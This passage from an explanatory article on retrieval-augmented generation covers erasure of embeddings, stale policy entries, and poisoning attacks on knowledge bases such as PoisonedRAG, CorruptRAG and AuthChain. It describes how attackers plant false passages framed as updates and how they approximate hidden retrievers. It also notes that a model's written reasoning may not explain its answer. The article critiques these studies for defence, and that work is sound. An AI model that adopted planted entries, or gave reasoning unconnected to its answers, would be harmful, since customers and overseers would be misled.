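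Soft deletion avoids the repair by marking the point as deleted. Searches can still pass through the point but leave it out of the results. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 entries in ChromaDB, a widely used vector database, and then read the index file directly. All 500 embeddings were still there, practically identical to the originals. The HNSW index they tested in FAISS has no delete function. They couldn't read the files of a third product, Weaviate, but its storage grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. This is weaker evidence that the embeddings remained, since some databases remove marked entries in a later clean-up.

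Rebuilding the index without the deleted points removes them from the live file. In one of the paper's tests this took 2.25 seconds, while marking points as deleted took almost no time. Another comparison in the paper implies that building a new graph from 100,000 embeddings takes about half a minute. At that speed, Wikipedia's 21 million passages would take nearly two hours, and probably more because finding each new point's neighbours takes longer in a larger graph. The old index can stay in use during the rebuild if there is room for both. The shop doesn't need to recompute the embeddings unless it also changes the encoder, so a nightly rebuild is practical for a small knowledge base.

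### What deleted embeddings reveal

Chakraborttii and colleagues used an existing program that reconstructs text from embeddings to test whether an intruder could recover the deleted text from what remained. They assumed the intruder had access to the database's files, for example through a badly configured cloud account or a backup, but not to the original text.

The program recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places from deleted entries about 98 living people on Wikipedia. It recovered 49.9% of surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses from 1,000 invented patient records, but no dates of birth or record numbers. When given 200 lists of random numbers as a check, it produced no text containing a patient's surname.

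How much text can be recovered from embeddings depends heavily on the material and the encoder. The paper measures overlap between original and reconstructed text on a scale from 0 to 1. Wikipedia entries scored 0.207, while embeddings ruined with random noise still scored about 0.07, because fluent generic text shares some words with almost any text. Real notes from an intensive care unit scored 0.005, although further training on medical text raised this to 0.232. OpenAI's embeddings scored 0.020, which undercuts the paper's claim that an intruder doesn't need to know which encoder the victim used. The paper tested that claim by reconstructing text from one encoder's embeddings and judging it with other encoders, which doesn't show that text can be reconstructed from the other encoders' embeddings.

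This matters for the support tickets, which contain names and complaints, but not for the refund rule, which was already public. If the database also keeps a deleted ticket's text in its files, an intruder can read it without reconstructing it.

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the deleted embeddings and destroying the key, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 entries and reduced recovery to zero. Neither this method nor rebuilding the index protects an old backup, because an intruder could have copied the file beforehand. They rate encryption above rebuilding because of this weakness in rebuilding, but acknowledge later in the paper that encryption shares it. Encryption also leaves meaningless points in the graph, which makes the remaining records harder to find. The share of the ten true nearest neighbours that searches found fell from 100% to 90.4%.

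### What deletion does to later answers

Soft-deleted points, which are hidden but not removed, barely slow a search. With 50 of 1,000 points soft-deleted, each search took 34.8 microseconds, compared with 33.3 after real removal. Chakraborttii and colleagues also report that 95% of the result sets differed between soft deletion and real removal. However, they placed their test questions right beside the deleted points, where any difference would be greatest, and counted a set as different even if only one entry had changed. The figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary customer would get different entries, or a different answer.

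Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *Ghost Echoes* that a deleted record still influences searches even though it never appears in the results. They used 500 invented personal records in ChromaDB. For each of 18 records, they found a question for which it ranked first, deleted the record and asked the question again. They did this on three versions of the index, for a total of 54 trials.

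Researchers measured how far the average embedding of the top five results moved after they deleted a record. The median shift was 0.152 when they deleted the first-ranked record and 0.041 when they deleted a similar record from outside the top five. Deleting the first-ranked record caused the larger shift in 53 of the 54 trials. The researchers attribute the difference to links in the graph that the deleted record left behind.

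There is a much simpler explanation. Deleting the first of five results brings another record into the list, and that alone moves the average. Their own worked example shows this with three results in two dimensions:

| | Results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.4), (0.8, 0.1) | (0.800, 0.233) |
| After | (0.7, 0.4), (0.8, 0.1), (0.5, 0.6) | (0.667, 0.367) |

The average changes by 0.188. The calculation doesn't involve a graph, so a search that compared the question with every record would give the same result. Deleting a record from outside the top five isn't a fair comparison, because it removes nothing from the list.

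The rebuild test also suggests that leftover links didn't cause the movement. Mukkuzhi and colleagues built an index from only the remaining records, and the movement was still 0.152. They take this as evidence that rebuilding fails, but such an index meets their own definition of complete erasure, which is that search results match those of a system in which the record never existed. They also propose a repair to the graph that reduces the movement to 0.001. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, because a list that has lost its first result should have a different average.

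The smaller movement, 0.041, may well come from the graph, because an exhaustive search would give zero there. Mukkuzhi and colleagues also found that deleting six well-connected records from one region reduced a measure of search quality there by 74%. They don't report whether a rebuild would have restored the quality, but the drop is a reason to test searches after deleting many entries at once.

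The experiment shows a privacy risk, because someone who can ask questions before and after a deletion can sometimes detect it. With five questions, detection reached 61.1%. The observer must already suspect that a particular record existed, and detecting the deletion doesn't reveal the record's text.

Deleting an entry can lead to wrong answers because the retriever may return another entry in its place. Mukkuzhi and colleagues report that changed search results led to wrong instructions for patients in an exploratory test with a small language model. The shop could have the same problem even if the graph has no faults. If it deletes the refund rule and adds no replacement, a retriever that returns two entries will supply the packaging rule and "Delivery takes three to five days". The assistant might then tell a customer that refunds are possible for five days, or answer "30 days" from its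 weights. A minimum similarity score would help, as would an entry stating that the refund policy is under review.

### What the EU right to erasure asks

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or when the person withdraws the consent that was its only legal basis for holding the data. Exceptions include data that the organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim.

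The right doesn't apply to the refund rule because the rule isn't personal data. But a support ticket with a customer's name is personal data, so if that customer makes a valid request, the shop has to consider the ticket, its passages and embeddings, any summary that mentions the customer, and cached answers based on the ticket.

The article doesn't prescribe a technical method or mention embeddings. Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that soft deletion may not be enough because the data remains recoverable. The names they recovered support treating at least some embeddings as personal data. The researchers also cite 2019 European guidelines for a rule that erasure must be verifiable and irreversible, but those guidelines concern requests to remove search engine results, so they only weakly support a rule about databases. Neither Ghost Vectors nor Ghost Echoes cites a court ruling on soft-deleted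 embeddings.

The cautious way to handle the ticket is to hide it at once, delete its text and derived copies, rebuild the index, and let old backups expire on a fixed schedule. The shop has good reason to keep the old 30-day refund rule, though, because it may need the entry to settle a dispute about a request from May. As long as the entry stays searchable, the assistant has to recognise that it no longer applies to new requests.

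## Outdated entries and conflicting versions

Suppose the shop keeps the 30-day entry searchable for old disputes. In July 2026 a customer asks, "How long do I have to get my money back?" Two entries in the knowledge base answer the question. The 30-day one was added in good faith, but it is a stale entry, meaning it was once true but no longer applies.

### Why both entries get nearly the same score

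Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, points out that a question about a policy is almost equally similar to its "30 days" and "60 days" versions. Han, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs*, describe the same problem with two sentences that give a company's revenue in 2021 and 2022 and differ only in the year and the amount.

Geometry limits how far the two scores can differ. If every embedding has length 1, then for any question q

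|cos(q, d₃₀) − cos(q, d₆₀)| ≤ ‖d₃₀ − d₆₀‖ = √(2 − 2 cos(d₃₀, d₆₀))

The right-hand side is the distance between the two entries. In Patil's test, passages with one altered number had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals. At that similarity the distance is √0.0072, or about 0.085, so a question's similarity to the two versions can't differ by more than that. For a question close to both entries the limit is lower, about 0.024 if its similarity to them is around 0.96. The customer's question contains neither a number nor a date, so incidental wording, rather than which rule is in force, determines which entry ranks first.

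### How often outdated passages reach the model

To measure the problem, *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and marked the sentences that had changed. A small model, trained on 2,000 human-checked sentence pairs, separated changes of fact from changes of wording with 96.8% accuracy. A larger model then turned each change of fact into a question with a current answer and an outdated one. The result was 96,124 questions and a search engine over 219,463 documents, which include old and new versions of the articles.

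The table shows how often the top five search results included a document with the current answer, and how often they included one with the outdated answer.

| Search | Current | Outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Keyword search that lowers the score of older documents | 70.2% | 49.5% |

Without the time adjustment, the search found outdated documents slightly more often than current ones. With it, outdated documents still appeared for half of the questions, and the current document dropped out of the results for about 17%, perhaps because newer pages on related subjects ranked above it.

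Embedding models did no better at telling current passages from outdated ones. The best one Ouyang and colleagues tested, combined with a second model that reranks the results, found current passages for 77.5% of questions and outdated ones for 56.8%. The time adjustment was their default setting, so it may explain part of the gap. Reranking raised both rates, as expected from a model that judges only relevance.

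They then tested how an outdated passage affects the answer. Each model received three passages, the date each was last changed, the current date, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. In the first case, one passage was current and two were irrelevant. In the second, an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones.

| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
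|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0% | 4.3% | 81.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% | 4.9% | 66.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% | 4.1% | 54.5% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model declined to answer. Irrelevant passages did little harm by comparison. Increasing their number from two to six lowered Llama-70B's share of right answers by less than half a percentage point.

The best order for the passages depended on the model. Llama-70B answered correctly 88.4% of the time with the newest passage first, but only 73.5% with the oldest first. Qwen-7B did better with the oldest first, at 63.9% compared with 41.4% for newest first. An order tuned for one model may therefore lower accuracy on another.

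Ouyang and colleagues also asked the models whether each passage was up to date. Llama-70B answered 4.2% of questions wrongly when it judged both passages correctly, and 72.7% when it misjudged both. When it correctly identified the outdated passage but not the current one, it still answered 35.9% wrongly.

These outdated passages are earlier versions of the same articles, so they resemble the current ones more closely than most old web pages would. That makes the test hard, but the shop has much the same problem with two versions of one help page.

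### When the model's memory disagrees with the context

If the retriever returns only the stale entry, the right answer may still be in the model's weights. Whether the customer gets it depends on which source the model follows. *ClashEval* (2024) measured this for six models of that time. These are the results for questions on which the model's own answer was right and the context was wrong:

| Model | Kept its own answer | Took the answer from the context |
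|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% |

The sixth model, Llama-3, kept its own answer only 20.8% of the time. When the context was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the five models in the table followed the context 84% to 90% of the time. Retrieval works because models follow the context in this way. A model that relied more on its weights would repeat fewer stale entries, but it would also be less likely to use the 60-day rule.

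More recent work tries to make the model decide case by case. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, use the term context compliance for cases where the retrieved text determines the answer despite conflicting with what the model learned in training. In their most extreme test, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions about common misconceptions, each with the misconception as the only retrieved text. The model answered 15.0% correctly. They did not run the same questions without the text, so we can't tell how many of the other answers the text caused.

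Their method asks the model to write out five steps:

1. Give the answer that the context supports.
2. Give the answer from its own knowledge.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the statement responsible and judge whether it contradicts established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

They tested this on 2,250 questions, once with the original context and once with a context that a language model had altered.

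| | Original context | Altered context |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 84.9% | 63.0% |
| Five steps | 67.2% | 78.1% |

The five-step method gains 15.1 points when the context is wrong and loses 17.7 when it is right, so it helps overall only if the context is wrong for more than about 54% of questions. A team whose knowledge base supplies wrong context that often should repair it first.

The method also helped little with alterations concerning time, which is where the shop needs it. It raised accuracy from 58.4% to 88.0% on swapped names, but the rise from 68.8% to 71.3% on alterations concerning time was within the margin of error. The fourth step may explain this. "Refunds within 30 days" contradicts neither history nor science, and a model's general knowledge can't show that it is out of date.

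Chen and colleagues also tested whether the written steps determine the answer. They inserted a line into the model's reasoning with a false statement that no conflict existed and an instruction to trust the context. Gemini's accuracy on altered contexts fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, though the drop may partly reflect obedience to the instruction. The same line barely changed the accuracy of three Claude models, even though the five steps had somewhat improved their answers. Still, an employee who reads a model's account of how it settled a conflict can't assume that the account explains the answer.

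### Genuine documents that overturn correct answers

The altered texts in that study were invented, whereas *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) used facts that had really changed. Its 317 reversals come from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, in 2024 the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies on unclear laws. A 2020 text describing that doctrine was accurate when it was written. Despite the word "poisoning" in the title, the study involves no attacker.

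The study counts only answers that the document made worse:

overturned share = answers right without the document but not with it / answers right without the document

Each model first answered without any document, then with one outdated document. In the neutral version, a heading gave only the document's year. In other versions, the heading described the document as the most current one, or the prompt told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model knew. These are the overturned shares for two small models on medical questions:

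| Presentation | Qwen2.5-7B (51 questions) | Llama-3.1-8B (53 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" heading | 61% | 34% |
| Told to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| Both | 76% | 66% |

The neutral figures are the better measure of misplaced trust, since a model that follows a document because it was told to isn't misplacing its trust. But the higher figures may be closer to what a shop would see, because many operators tell their assistants to answer from the help pages even when the model would have answered differently.

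With that instruction, the outdated document overturned between 66% and 91% of correct medical answers in four open models. The shares were lower in law (20% to 62%), platform policy (41% to 54%) and software (17% to 35%). Larger models were not reliably safer. Llama-3.1-70B had both the highest share, 91% in medicine, and the lowest, 17% in software.

GPT-5.5, a much stronger commercial model, answered at least 92% of the questions in every field correctly without help. One outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though the samples outside medicine are small. Ahmed and colleagues probably used the same instruction here as in their main comparison, so these results don't show how GPT-5.5 would treat a neutral document. The medical result does show that being able to answer correctly without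 help offers little protection.

The researchers then replaced each outdated medical document with a current one and kept the instruction. Six open models answered 86 or 87 of the 87 questions correctly. The current documents corrected 97% to 100% of the answers that had been wrong and made no correct answer wrong. Because the models tend to follow the document they are given, an outdated one can mislead them and a current one corrects almost all their errors. This is a good reason to fix the selection of entries before trying to make the model more sceptical.

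### Dates and explicit end dates

The obvious remedy is to show the model when each entry was written. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 reversals for which official sources establish when the old rule stopped applying. They gave the model the same old document twice and changed only the stated date of the question, from a day when the rule still held to a day after it had lapsed. A model that takes the date into account should give the old answer the first time and the new one the second.

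They measured the gap between the two cases:

gap = share of old answers while the rule held − share of old answers after it lapsed

For instance, a model that gives the old answer on all 50 questions before the change and on 44 of 50 after it has a gap of 1.00 − 0.88 = 0.12. A perfect model would have a gap of 1. In two further versions, the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

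| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably work out from dates whether a document still applies. This is a little harsh, since even a careful human reader couldn't infer from a 2020 document and a 2026 question that a rule ended in 2024. A model can give the new answer only if it learned about the change in training. The stronger result, in the other columns, is that large models use the end date almost perfectly once the prompt includes it, while small ones often fail to apply it.

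The study traced this effect inside the two large models with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Copying the values at the question's date from the run where the rule held into the run where it had lapsed transferred nearly all of the preference for the old answer. Copying those at the document's date had almost no effect, as expected, because that date was the same in both runs. Some of the components involved also contributed when the models compared ordinary numbers with a threshold, so the models seem to treat an end date as another such comparison. This part used only 20 questions per model, each with two possible answers, so free-form answers may work differently.

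Asking a small model to judge the document first doesn't help much. Llama-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen-7B labelled 76 of the outdated ones as uncertain. In a separate test, both models usually followed documents they had judged superseded or uncertain. When told to follow the document, they failed to give the current answer on about seven in ten of those questions.

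### Ranking entries by age

Instead of leaving the decision to the model, the retriever can prefer newer entries. One way is to add a recency term that halves with every year of age:

s = 0.8 × similarity + 0.2 × 2^(−age / 12 months)

Suppose a search about returns finds a blog post, two versions of a shop's policy, and a ten-year-old consumer-protection statute that is still in force.

| Entry | Similarity | Age | Recency term before weighting | Score |
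|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | 0.84 | 1 month | 0.944 | 0.861 |
| Blog post | 0.70 | 1 month | 0.944 | 0.749 |
| Old policy | 0.86 | 24 months | 0.250 | 0.738 |
| Statute | 0.90 | 120 months | 0.001 | 0.720 |

The formula correctly ranks the new policy above the old one, although the old one is slightly more similar to the question. But it also ranks the blog post above the statute, which now comes last of the four despite being the closest match.

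Lowering the weight on recency to anywhere between about 3% and 17% ranks both pairs correctly. But if the blog post's similarity were 0.88 instead of 0.70, no weight would work, because the weight would have to be below 2.1% to keep the statute ahead and above 2.8% to keep the new policy ahead. A single weight can fail because laws, policies and prices go out of date at very different speeds.

Ahmed and colleagues tested a formula of this kind that weighted similarity and recency equally and added a small bonus for wording that marks a document as a replacement. Each question had one current document and two outdated ones. The table shows the overturned share when the search ranked by similarity alone and when it used the formula with correct dates.

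| Questions and model | Similarity alone | With recency |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

The improvement of 4.6 to 10 points is real in at least three of the four cases, but more than half of the correct answers were still lost. Without dates, the formula's effect on the share ranged from a 4-point improvement to a 1-point decline. With wrong dates, the formula never selected the current document in any field, which was worse than ignoring dates.

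Dates can easily be wrong. If the shop moves its website to a new system and the software records the day of the move as each page's date, an old manual will appear as recent as the current policy.

Xu's system, SmartVector, combines similarity with a recency term that halves every 30 days, a trust score based on the type of source, and links between entries. The test used an artificial collection of 258 entries, in which 60 policies each had four versions with different numbers. Some policies also had a recent chat message with a wrong number. When the question asked for the current value, similarity alone picked an outdated version 35.0% of the time. Adding only the recency term reduced this to 6.7%, while the full system reduced it to 13.3%.

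The full system did worse because its trust score favoured official sources, and many of the official entries were old versions. Even on questions where a wrong chat message competed with the policy, it did no better than similarity alone (61.9% right for both), while the simpler time score reached 71.4%. These percentages fit 21 questions, but the paper reports 18. Xu acknowledges that the collection came from templates, that the search matched words instead of modern embeddings, and that the main results come from a single random version of the data. The results show that the idea can work, but not how much it would help a real shop.

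### Version graphs

*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) stores the relation between versions instead of guessing it from age. In its example, a programmer asks how stable a function is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a widely used programming system. Similarity search returns passages from the documentation of three versions, one of which marks the function as obsolete, and the model can't determine which passage applies.

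VersionRAG prepares the collection as follows:

1. A language model reads the first pages of each document and extracts its title and version.
2. Software groups the versions of each document and links them in order.
3. It splits the text into passages and stores each passage's version with its embedding.
4. It compares neighbouring versions, and a language model describes each difference. The description becomes an entry of its own.

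A language model first classifies each question as being about the content of a version, the list of versions, or a change between versions. For questions about content, the system searches only the passages of the version named in the question. For questions about changes, it searches the descriptions of differences between versions.

On 100 questions about 34 technical documents, VersionRAG answered 90% correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval and 64% for GraphRAG, which connects names and concepts but doesn't link versions. VersionRAG correctly answered all 20 questions about the content of a particular version, while ordinary retrieval correctly answered 55% of them. VersionRAG did worst on changes that no release note mentioned, with 6 of 10 correct, but the other two systems each got at most one right.

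These gains depend on the model that builds the graph and sorts the questions. With Llama 3 8B doing both, VersionRAG scored 55%, only 8 points above ordinary retrieval. The gains also depend on documents having their version number in the first pages. VersionRAG can't connect calendar dates with versions, so it can't answer questions about what changed in a certain quarter. That would be a serious gap for the shop, because customers know when they bought something but not which version of the returns page applied.

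### Temporal graphs

TG-RAG, a system built by Han and colleagues, uses a language model to turn documents into facts with four parts: two names, the relation between them and a time. A company's revenue for 2021 and its revenue for 2022 therefore become separate links instead of nearly identical embeddings. The system also arranges the times in a hierarchy of years, quarters, months and days, with a written summary for each.

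For a question about a specific fact, the system first works out which times the question covers, T. It then scores each link by

score(link) = score(first name) + score(second name) if the link's time is in T, and 0 otherwise

and passes the model the original passages with the best links. Similarity still determines which links the system considers, but a fact from the wrong year scores zero however similar its wording.

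Han and colleagues tested this on 480 transcripts of companies' quarterly calls with investors, from 2020 to 2024. On questions about the years up to 2023, 59.9% of the statements in TG-RAG's answers were correct and 21.0% were wrong. With ordinary retrieval, 38.5% were correct and 29.0% were wrong. When given exactly the right passages, the same model reached 90.2% correct, so retrieval still caused most of the errors.

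The researchers then added the transcripts for 2024. TG-RAG's share of correct statements fell only from 59.9% to 58.7% on the older questions and was 61.7% on the new ones. The update used 3.6 million language-model tokens, compared with 37.8 million for GraphRAG, because TG-RAG rewrites only the summaries for periods that the new documents affect.

Quarterly revenue is easier to handle than a refund rule, partly because a figure for 2021 remains true of 2021 and questions usually name the period. A rule applies over an interval, often with no known end. If the graph records only that the 60-day rule dates from June 2026, a search for facts from October may miss it, even though the rule is still in force.

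### Recording which entry replaces which

The most direct solution uses the validity interval and the "replaces" field that the shop can record for each entry. The software determines the date t that the question concerns and keeps an entry only if

start ≤ t ≤ end

where an entry without an end date counts as still valid. A comparison like this is trivial for software, even though the small models in the study by Ahmed and colleagues often got it wrong.

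The date t can be in the past. Suppose a customer writes in July to ask why the shop refused a refund she requested on 28 May. With t set to 28 May, the filter returns the 30-day rule, and the assistant can explain the refusal. A recency score would favour the 60-day rule, and the assistant might wrongly apologise for the refusal. Xu's test included 60 questions about the value of a policy on a past date. With similarity alone, 1.7% of the answers were correct, compared with 71.7% for the version with a time score calculated for that date.

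The results for current documents suggest that once the filter has removed the stale entry, the model will nearly always follow the one that remains. If the software can't determine t, the time of the request, it can pass both rules, with their end dates written out, to a large model, or the assistant can ask the customer when she made the request.

The filter makes mistakes when its fields are wrong. If an employee enters 31 May 2025 as the end of the old rule instead of 31 May 2026, the assistant has no refund rule for a year of past requests. Links between entries can also be too broad. If the 60-day rule applies only to domestic orders, marking the 30-day entry as replaced hides a rule that foreign customers still need, so the shop should split that entry by country first. Pages from other websites usually have no end date, so their age is the only clue to whether they are outdated.

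All of these methods also rely on the recorded dates and links without verifying them. Someone who plants a false entry can give it a recent date and mark it as the replacement for the true one.

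## False documents planted in a knowledge base

Someone who plants a false entry chooses its wording, its date and the question it is meant to answer, whereas an entry goes stale by accident. Suppose a competitor wants the shop's assistant to tell customers that they have only 6 days to ask for a refund. The competitor can't change the help page, the retriever or the model, but anyone can submit a support ticket, and the shop adds its tickets to the knowledge base.

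### What the attacker can write, know and target

Researchers start from a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who picks a question and a false answer, and who can add a few texts to the store but can't read it or query the language model. Later papers mostly keep these assumptions, though some give the attacker more information. One attack also requires the attacker to know the true answer, which is easy to get by asking the assistant beforehand.

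In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's weights, which is realistic when a system uses a public retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default. In the black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the retriever. In the main test by Zou and colleagues, the attack succeeded on 97% of the targeted questions in both settings. A hidden retriever may not stay secret, since *FlippedRAG* (2025) shows that an attacker can build an approximate copy of one by studying the system's responses.

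Most of these attacks target one known question. Others target all questions that contain a chosen word or concern a chosen subject. In their survey, Xu and colleagues count 31 of 64 attack papers with such broad targets, including attempts to extract private data from a knowledge base. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers address broad targets.

### Why a large store gives little protection

A poisoned entry must meet two conditions. The retriever has to select it, and the model has to adopt its answer.

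For the first condition, the entry p only has to score higher for the question q than the genuine entry in the last available place:

s(q, p) > s_k(q)

Here s_k(q) is the k-th highest score among the genuine entries. In the earlier shop example, the refund rule scored 0.96 and the packaging rule 0.64. If the assistant reads two entries, a false refund rule needs a score above 0.64 to be one of them. Adding a million entries about warehouse shifts wouldn't raise that threshold, because none of them would be close to the question. Raising it would take more genuine entries about refunds.

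Zou and colleagues tested the attack with the same questions on two stores. It succeeded 97% of the time with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages and 95% with 21 million. Their five planted passages were about 0.0002% of the smaller store, but they could fill the whole context because the system read only five passages.

They also tested the conditions separately. Entries built only to be retrieved took every place in the context, but the model gave the false answer only 3% of the time. Entries that stated the false answer, with no special effort to rank highly, took about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. This suggests that ordinary misinformation on the right subject can often lead the model to a false answer.

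### Five false passages for each question

PoisonedRAG reported its 97% success rate on 100 factual questions from Natural Questions. Zou and colleagues added five false passages for each question and tested PaLM 2, a Google model that answered 70% of the questions correctly without an attack. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and several small open ones, the black-box success rate on these questions ranged from 88% to 97%. The range was 93% to 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, and 89% to 96% on MS MARCO, which uses web pages.

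These rates depend heavily on the number of planted passages matching the number of places in the context, which was five. On Natural Questions, planted passages filled 96% of the places, so the model rarely saw a genuine one. The experiment therefore shows that models answer from the context they get, which is what their operators want. It provides little evidence about whether a model would follow a false passage over a true one beside it.

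The attack succeeded less often against an agent that wrote its own searches, with rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three question sets. One likely reason is that the attacker had prepared for the user's question, not the agent's searches. Differences in how users phrase a question are a smaller obstacle, since the attack still succeeded 87% of the time when a language model reworded the target questions from Natural Questions.

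The software counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the model's response, so "One entry gives 6 days, but the current period is 60" would count as a success. When the researchers checked the responses by hand, the success rates changed modestly. GPT-4's fell from 97% to 92%, and PaLM 2's rose from 97% to 98%.

### One false passage among genuine ones

A single planted passage can't fill the context, so the model has to choose it over the other retrieved passages. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) limited PoisonedRAG to one passage per question and tested it on four GPT models. The retriever still selected the planted passage for 99% of the Natural Questions targets, but the attack succeeded only 52% to 69% of the time, so nearly all of the failures happened after retrieval.

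The CorruptRAG attack raised the success rate to between 85% and 97% with one planted passage and no access to the retriever. The rate stayed similar when the system read 30 passages instead of five, so adding genuine passages did not stop the attack. The context may also contain fewer passages that contradict the false one than its size suggests. For most of the 50 ordinary questions that Zhang and colleagues examined, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer.

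*One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes AuthChain, an attack that also plants one passage and targets both complicated and simple questions. Chang, Li and colleagues tested it with each question set's full knowledge base on six models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The attack's success rate averaged 77.8% on Natural Questions, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 87.0% on HotpotQA.

These attacks present the false answer as more recent or better supported than the true one, so a model can't easily tell them apart from a genuine correction. If the shop replaces 30 days with 60, the new page also contradicts older entries and is presented as current. An instruction to prefer the newest information can therefore also favour a planted entry.

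In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) also present the false answer as an update. They report success rates of 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO, using four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. But their Natural Questions store held only 115 to 127 genuine passages. They added 100 poisoned ones, one for each question, so the attacker had written 44% to 47% of the store and the retriever could hardly avoid poisoned entries.

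The attack was harder in the MS MARCO test, which had 9,139 genuine passages. A planted passage reached the top five for 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on only slightly fewer. So most failures seem to have come from retrieval, unlike those of the single PoisonedRAG passage.

### Why the success rates can't be ranked

Lu and colleagues also ran the earlier attacks on their own system, again with one passage per question. The table compares their results on Natural Questions with those from the other single-passage tests.

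| Attack | Earlier test | Test by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 52–69% | 30–46% |
| CorruptRAG, template version | 89–97% | 47–58% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 85–95% | 73–77% |
| AuthChain | 77.8% on average | 80–83% |

In the earlier tests, both versions of CorruptRAG look stronger than AuthChain. In the new test, AuthChain beats both. But on MS MARCO, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG beats AuthChain on three of the four models.

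The tests differ in their language models, stores, retrievers, questions, false answers and definitions of success. In the AuthChain and PoisonedRAG tests, an attack succeeded if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. Lu and colleagues had a language model judge whether the system had adopted the false answer, and excluded cases where the system had given that answer before the attack.

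Even within the new test, small differences in success rates are weak evidence that one attack is better than another. With 100 questions, a measured rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and ToxicRAG's lead over the best earlier attack ranged from 0 to 11 points. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that the attacks may have faced different samples of questions. Outsiders succeeded only 13% of the time against Patil's undefended system, described earlier, which also suggests that success rates depend heavily on the setup.

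None of these four attack papers tested a model as strong as those that companies sell in late 2026. A stronger model might notice a suspicious update more often, but it may still follow a false document even when it knows the right answer. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, one outdated document led GPT-5.5 to abandon most of its correct medical answers, though the model had probably been instructed to follow the document.

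### Shifting opinions across a subject

*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could tilt a system's answers to a whole set of questions on a controversial subject. A question such as whether governments should regulate genetic testing has no single right answer, unlike one about the length of a refund period.

The researchers took arguments for and against from ProCon.org, a website about public debates, and had GPT-4o write up to 40 different questions on each topic. For each side, they chose the five lowest-ranked documents and edited them lightly to rank higher across all the questions. The tests used the same questions, so they don't show how well the edits would work on questions the attacker hadn't seen. The system read three passages per question and answered with either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. Another model scored each answer 0 for opposing,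 1 for neutral or 2 for supporting.

With one common retriever, the attack raised the share of top-three passages on the attacker's side by 22 to 26 percentage points. The average answer moved by 0.49 points for Qwen and 0.48 for Llama, but answers also varied by about 0.23 points without an attack, because these models don't always answer the same way twice. Subtracting this variation leaves 0.26 for Qwen and 0.24 for Llama, equivalent to about one answer in four moving by one step, for example from neutral to supporting. PoisonedRAG, adapted to the same task, moved answers by 0.09 and 0.10 points.

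The score counts movement in either direction, so it can't by itself show that the answers moved towards the attacker's side, though the change in the retrieved passages makes that likely. Gong and colleagues also report that users' positions shifted by more than 16% after they used the altered system.

An average shift of a quarter of a point is much less dramatic than a 97% success rate, but it may be harder to notice. The promoted documents can be genuine opinion pieces with few or no false statements, so no single answer has to be wrong, and an employee who checks one will find real arguments behind it. The bias is noticeable only when someone compares many answers on the same subject.

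### Instructions hidden in an entry

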